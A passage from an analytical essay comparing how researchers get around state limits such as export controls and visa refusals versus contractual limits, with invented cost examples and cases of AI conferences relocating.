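Because Congress had removed ordinary judicial review, the company had to show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. A mistake that would overturn another agency's decision was not enough. Quoting an earlier case, the judges called this kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt that is unlikely to succeed. They found that a catch-all clause in the Act could cover human rights, and said they owed the government extra deference on foreign policy. They also doubted that a court could intervene merely because the department had broken its own regulations.

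Moloney (2025) accepts that listings protect national security but criticises them as slow, opaque and subject to little judicial review. The government has tried to widen its freedom from ordinary procedure. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that controls on people and goods crossing the border were a foreign affairs function, which would excuse other agencies from consulting the public. Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) quotes lawyers who expect judges to decide for themselves how far that exemption goes. The notice made little difference to BIS, which already had its own exemption.

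### Choosing the cheapest option

A researcher who meets a limit can comply with it, renegotiate it, use a substitute, move the work elsewhere or break the rule. Each option takes money and time, and some risk failure or punishment. A researcher who considers only these burdens will choose the least burdensome option, or give up if even that is more than the work is worth.

Suppose the American laboratory has genetically modified the Heidelberg cells and wants the Shanghai group to test a drug on them because it has an unusual imaging method. The hospital's agreement forbids passing the cells on. The figures in this example are invented.

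- **Comply.** The laboratory learns the imaging method and does the tests itself, for $70,000.
- **Substitute.** It makes the same modification in a similar line from a repository and sends that to Shanghai, for $40,000.
- **Renegotiate.** Talks with the hospital cost $15,000 and have a 70% chance of success. If they fail, the laboratory falls back on the repository. The average cost is $15,000 + 0.3 × $40,000 = $27,000.
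- **Relocate.** A scientist from Shanghai comes to the American laboratory for the tests, for $50,000.
- **Breach.** The laboratory sends the cells secretly. There is a 50% chance that the hospital finds out, which would cost $30,000 in damages and $90,000 in lost opportunities, because other suppliers would stop trusting the laboratory. The average cost is 0.5 × $120,000 = $60,000.

The laboratory should talk to the hospital. If the laboratory risked only damages, secretly breaching the contract would be its cheapest option, at $15,000. In this example, the laboratory's need for future materials therefore protects the hospital better than the law does.

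Now suppose the hospital consents, but BIS has listed the Shanghai group's university and refuses a licence. Doing the tests at home still costs $70,000. A new application costs $20,000 and has a 5% chance of approval. If it fails, the tests must still be done at home, so the average cost of reapplying is $20,000 + 0.95 × $70,000 = $86,500. A modified line from an American repository would need the same licence. The Shanghai group could lawfully order unmodified cells from a European repository and modify them itself, but that would cost $90,000.

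The visit from Shanghai now depends on a visa, which officials may well refuse to someone from a listed university. The tests cost $50,000 if theXX visa is granted and $80,000 if it is refused, including $10,000 wasted on the failed attempt. If the chance of getting a visa is one in four, the average cost is 0.25 × $50,000 + 0.75 × $80,000 = $72,500. If the laboratory broke the law, a 10% chance of losing $2 million in fines, legal costs and export rights would amount to an expected cost of $200,000, not counting the risk of prison.

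| Option | The hospital forbids it | BIS refuses a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | $70,000 | **$70,000** |
| Renegotiate | **$27,000** | $86,500 |
| Substitute | $40,000 | $90,000 |
| Relocate | $50,000 | $72,500 |
| Breach | $60,000 | $200,000 |

The science is the same in both cases, but the cheapest option costs more than twice as much when the state refuses. Every option except compliance is then too expensive to be worth trying. If the tests were worth $50,000 to the laboratory, it would go ahead despite the hospital's ban but give up after BIS's refusal.

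The result depends heavily on two guesses, that the hospital is willing to talk and that a similar cell line exists. Both are reasonable for a common cell type, but a rare tumour could change the result.

### Why institutions refuse lawful work

The example also assumes that the laboratory knows what the law forbids. Laboratories often don't, and severe penalties then deter legal work as well as illegal work.

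Suppose a collaboration is worth $50,000 to a university and an export violation would cost it $2 million. If the university cared only about money and expected any violation to be discovered, it should refuse the collaboration whenever the chance of illegality exceeded 2.5% ($50,000 ÷ $2 million). It would therefore turn down work that its lawyer was 97% sure was lawful. If instead the most it could lose was $100,000 in contract damages, it would accept a risk of up to 50%.

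Over-compliance means obeying a stricter rule than the one that exists. AAU and its partners feared that the Affiliates Rule would cause it. They expected smaller universities to struggle most with the extra checks, while the government was proposing to pay less towards universities' overheads. A university that can't afford an expert opinion has more reason to turn down a collaboration.

NeurIPS's mistake over sanctions in March 2026 had a similar effect, though it may have come from carelessness more than caution. Baptista reported that the China Association for Science and Technology stopped accepting applications for funding to attend, and said it would support domestic meetings or those that respected Chinese scholars. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) found that the fallout continued after NeurIPS had corrected its instructions. Some Chinese scientists turned down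 invitations to help oversee the review of papers.

Over-compliance is also hard to challenge. A scientist can ask BIS to reconsider a license refusal, but has no decision to appeal if the university never applied for a license.

### Conferences that moved

AI conferences are the clearest recent example of relocation, because a conference is easier to move abroad than a laboratory. NeurIPS added a second official site in Mexico City to its December 2025 meeting in San Diego, citing soaring attendance and the trouble some people had had getting visas. The Mexican site gave priority to authors who couldn't travel to San Diego, but it had room for only about 500 people, and NeurIPS received more than 21,500 papers that year.

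European researchers held a parallel meeting, EurIPS, in Copenhagen with NeurIPS's endorsement. Mulcrone reports in *How 3 Different Meetings Outmaneuvered Shifting Political Winds* that an organiser said it was for people who felt "intellectually homeless this year". These included people who could have entered the United States but preferred not to. EurIPS was only a partial workaround. *Towards decentralized ML conferences* (2025) complained that at least one author of every accepted paper still had to register for San Diego, whereas a virtual registration had been enough until 2024.

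IJCAI, another large AI conference, split its August 2025 meeting between Montreal and Guangzhou. IJCAI (2025) told delegates that if Canada refused them a visa, they could get an invitation letter for a Chinese one. The two countries were a good pair because their visa policies differ so much that few people will be refused by both. But IJCAI allowed no remote presentations and reserved the right to remove papers that nobody presented in person, so an author who could enter neither country risked losing the publication.

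The 2026 NeurIPS meeting opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December. NeurIPS (2026) describes its goal as fair access for participants worldwide. This is vaguer than the reason it gave for Mexico City, so American visa policy may be only part of the explanation. Each accepted paper guarantees one author a place, but only at the site the organisers assign. They consider authors' needs and preferences, and use a partly random process if a site fills up. An author who can't get an American visa could therefore be assigned a place in Atlanta.

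Moving NeurIPS to Sydney has not freed it from American law. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* explains that the foundation that runs the conference is under American jurisdiction, so it can't publish work from anyone on the Treasury's main sanctions list, wherever the work is presented. The move also adds Australian rules, and NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2026* directs attendees to both countries' sanctions lists. Some researchers wanted the foundation itself to leave the United States, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. That would be much harder than holding the conference abroad.

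Moving a conference out of the United States also shuts out a different group. In an e-mail discussion among programming-language researchers, *Could we temporarily stop having conferences in the US?*, some pointed out that foreign colleagues in America on single-entry visas might not get back in after a trip abroad, so a meeting in Atlanta is more accessible to them. Physics Today's *Conference organizers, potential participants fault US policies for falling attendance* adds that Chinese visitors have trouble entering India, that some nationalities struggle to get European visas in time, and that organisers often book venues years ahead. Holding a conference at several sites at once seems better than moving it to a single new one, though people at different sites can't meet each other.

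Other conferences have stayed in the United States. CVPR, a computer vision meeting with more than 10,000 participants a year, was in Denver in June 2026 and will be in Seattle next year. NeurIPS plans to meet in Europe in 2027 and return to the western United States in 2028, according to its *Future Meetings*. Outside AI, the Academy of Management, an association of business scholars, has chosen Vienna for its next annual meeting. One academic quoted in Times Higher Education's *European academics shun US business conference over Trump fears* welcomed the decision but thought it came too late.

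### Where state limits give way

Relocation also works for laboratories, at least rich ones. In 2007 Microsoft opened a software centre in Vancouver, partly to employ skilled people it couldn't bring into the United States. The economist Britta Glennon found that American multinationals hired roughly four people abroad for every ten H-1B workers they failed to get. Few universities have a foreign branch where they could place people. Moving can also fail against a determined government, as it did for the founders of Manus when China undid their sale to Meta.

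When a laboratory is free to publish its know-how, a state limit is often easier to get around than a contract. If the American laboratory has written a program that it can't lawfully e-mail to a listed university, it can usually release the code to everyone, which takes the program outside the export rules but also gives it to competitors. The laboratory owns the code, so nobody else has to agree. It couldn't do the same with the hospital's confidential data, because the contract forbids publishing it.

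A postdoc who can't get a visa may be able to work remotely. If she simulates tumours, she can log in to a computing cluster in the US from Shanghai, discuss open results by video and write papers with her would-be colleagues. But she can't culture cells remotely, and sending controlled code to her is still an export.

Courts have helped against general visa rules, such as the four-year limit on student stays, but under *Mandel* they still mostly cannot review individual visa refusals.

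A government may also relax its controls in exchange for something it wants. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a truce with China over rare earths. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licences, despite the Act's ban on application fees. A cancer laboratory can't make such a deal, because only another state or a very large company is likely to have something the government wants.

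Exemptions matter more in everyday research than any of these deals. The fundamental research exclusion lets most American laboratories teach and publish without thinking about licences. Restricted chips are also widely smuggled into China, which shows that enforcement is imperfect, but smuggling isn't an option for a law-abiding scientist.

### When a contract is just as hard to escape

Bargaining and substitution explain most of the difference in the invented example. If the hospital refuses to discuss its terms and no similar cell line exists, the laboratory's cheapest option is the visit from Shanghai, which raises its cost from $27,000 to $50,000. If the hospital also forbids visitors to touch the cells, obeying the contract costs $70,000, the same as obeying the licence refusal, and a secret breach becomes the cheapest option at $60,000. The laboratory then has no good lawful alternative,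 even though no government is involved.

Standard agreements and repositories don't help when the only source of a material refuses to use them. DuPont's control of its engineered mice came close to this, and scientists got better terms only with the help of NIH, a government agency.

Criminal law can also protect a private owner's secrets. Under the American Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing a trade secret can bring up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. The Act also covers people who knowingly receive a stolen secret, even if they never signed a contract with its owner. A chip company's manufacturing recipe has this protection as long as the company takes reasonable care to keep it secret. Anyone who works out the same recipe independently may use it under the Act, though an export control might still restrict them.

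Grant terms fall between the two, since a university agrees to them but can't find another funder the size of the federal government.

### When the claim holds

The claim is most convincing for advanced chips and other equipment that few companies can make. American rules cover nearly every seller, and neither a publication nor a video call can replace the hardware. The claim is also convincing for laboratory work that a particular person has to do in a particular country. In both cases the state controls every practical means of access, and the researcher has too little power to bargain with it.

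The claim that state limits are harder to route around than contracts fails for software and methods that scientists are free to publish, and for work that can move. With visa refusals, it can also depend on whose goal is at stake. A scientist who finds a good post in another country has got past the limit, but the American laboratory that wanted to hire her has not. The claim also fails when the only owner of something irreplaceable refuses to share it. If a scientist needs one particular tumour, a hospital's refusal blocks her as much as a state's would.

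When universities exchange ordinary materials, contracts are clearly easier to get around than state limits, because suppliers compete and most are willing to negotiate. It is hard to say which limit is stronger for a secret industrial process, since the company and the government will often both refuse.
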